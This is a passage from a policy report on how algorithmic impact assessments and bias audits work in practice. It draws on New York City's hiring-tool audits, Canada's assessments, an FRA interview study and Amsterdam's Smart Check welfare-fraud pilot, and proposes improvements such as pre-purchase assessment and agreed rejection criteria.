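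Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. In hundreds of hours, they found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. New York City keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

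Most published audits found no group with a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate, the level that the usual US rule of thumb treats as suspicious. But an employer with a bad result has reason not to publish it, because it could attract a discrimination claim. Gerchick and colleagues also show that applicants with missing demographic data could change the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 80%. If another 50 applicants who did not state their gender were all women, and 10 of them advanced, the women's rate would fall to a third and the ratio to 67%.

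Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the biases of their human recruiters.

### Counting Canada's assessments

Canada publishes its AIAs centrally, but dividing their number by the number of AI systems that departments are known to use would give a misleading compliance rate. A list of AI systems would include some that fall outside Canada's directive, such as a website translator, and omit systems that need an AIA but contain no AI.

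The useful figure would be the share of systems within the directive's scope that have a current AIA. Calculating it would require a list of all automated decision systems, including those that departments consider exempt, with the reason for each exemption. New York also lacks such a list. An assessment rule is hard to enforce if the organisation decides whether the rule applies and doesn't have to publish that decision.

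### What FRA heard from organisations

Compliance counts don't show how people inside an organisation carry out an assessment. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, FRA's 2025 study found no structured assessment of fundamental rights among organisations with potentially high-risk systems. The study is based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and FRA also held focus groups.

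Lack of knowledge partly explains that finding. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *FRA report calls for effective fundamental rights assessment of high-risk AI* (2025), many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Penalties alone would not fix this. An office that has only done DPIAs also needs examples, training and someone to ask about rights such as non-discrimination or education.

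A sample of 38 is too small to estimate how common good assessments are in Europe. Organisations that agree to an interview about fundamental rights may also take the subject more seriously than others, in which case good assessments would be rarer than in the sample. The interviews also took place around the time the AI Act was adopted, when many participants were uncertain what it would require. Repeating the study after December 2027 would show whether a legal duty improves the assessments or only increases their number.

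### Self-assessment and outside review

The most common objection to these assessments is that the organisation judges its own project. Outside review does not always solve this problem. A consulting firm and a data protection commission approved Smart Check before the tests revealed the first model's bias. The journalists learned more because they designed their own tests, which showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city had not examined in its bias analysis. The city had already stopped the pilot by then, so their review informed the public but did not affect the decision.

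New York requires independent auditors, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), its rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An outside reviewer who receives only a table of results from the employer can check little beyond the arithmetic. A better rule would let reviewers choose some of the tests and require the organisation to respond to their findings before launch.

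### Box-ticking and publication

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, objected that the city had applied every responsible-AI tool to a fundamentally bad idea. The city had a bias test, a human rights assessment and measures against automation bias, but none of these settled whether it should use people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. His objection was close to the Participation Council's objection about proportionality.

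Publishing the whole assessment lets outsiders see which questions the organisation avoided. Some evidence suggests that publication helps people, as immigration lawyers in Canada have used published AIAs to understand the systems that affect their clients. But it works only if the information stays complete and current. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second. A useful register would keep the original forecast and show the pilot results next to it.

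### Information that the provider holds

A deployer can't properly assess software if the provider withholds the necessary information. New York's law places the duty to assess on employers, but most lease their tools. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the training data and internal workings that an audit needs. Amsterdam did not have this problem because it built the model itself.

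The city and the journalists also tested a way to share evidence without sharing personal data. The journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real records and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists received results for eight demographic characteristics, before and after the correction. The work was slow, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the journalists had to trust the figures they received.

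A benefits office could write the same arrangement into its contract with a supplier. The supplier would keep its code but would have to run the office's tests on a fixed version and return the results before the office paid for a licence. A supplier has more reason than the city had to hide a poor result, so an independent expert should watch the tests or repeat some of them.

### Leaving out the people affected

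Officials can't reliably guess what welfare applicants will accept. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions, even when the researchers rewarded realistic estimates. The possibility of an appeal increased recipients' trust only slightly, so an office should not assume that a complaints line will resolve their objections.

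Amsterdam provides direct evidence that participation can change a design, because the city removed variables after listening to the council. But the council's influence was limited, because it joined about two years after the project began and could neither stop it nor require the city to answer its argument about proportionality. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported the plan and thought the group was too emotional. Still, a committee that would reject every version may be right about the one it is reviewing, and its members are the people a mistake would harm.

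The city could give such a committee a veto, but a small group may not represent all applicants, and some applicants might prefer a fairer algorithm to the existing caseworkers. A more modest rule would require the city to publish a reasoned reply to the committee's objections and let elected councillors vote before the pilot. In Amsterdam, the city informed councillors only in the month it planned to start the pilot.

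### Assessing after the decision to buy

Many assessments begin after managers have chosen a supplier, promised savings and announced a launch date, each of which makes it harder to refuse deployment. The remedy is to do the first assessment before the purchase and give someone the power to refuse. Groot Wassink used such a power on Smart Check against the wishes of people on the project, which is some evidence that it works. But he used it after four years of work, when investigations of the people flagged in the pilot had already begun.

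A benefits office can make it easier to reject software by agreeing on the conditions for rejection before it signs a contract. For example, it might decide to stop if the software finds no more ineligible claims than caseworkers do, or if the office can't rule out a gap between groups of more than 10% in wrong flags. The second condition determines how large the trial must be, because a pilot with 1,600 claims may be too small to rule out such a gap. The office would then have to run a longer trial, during which flags don't delay anyone's payment, or accept that it can't yet justify using the software.
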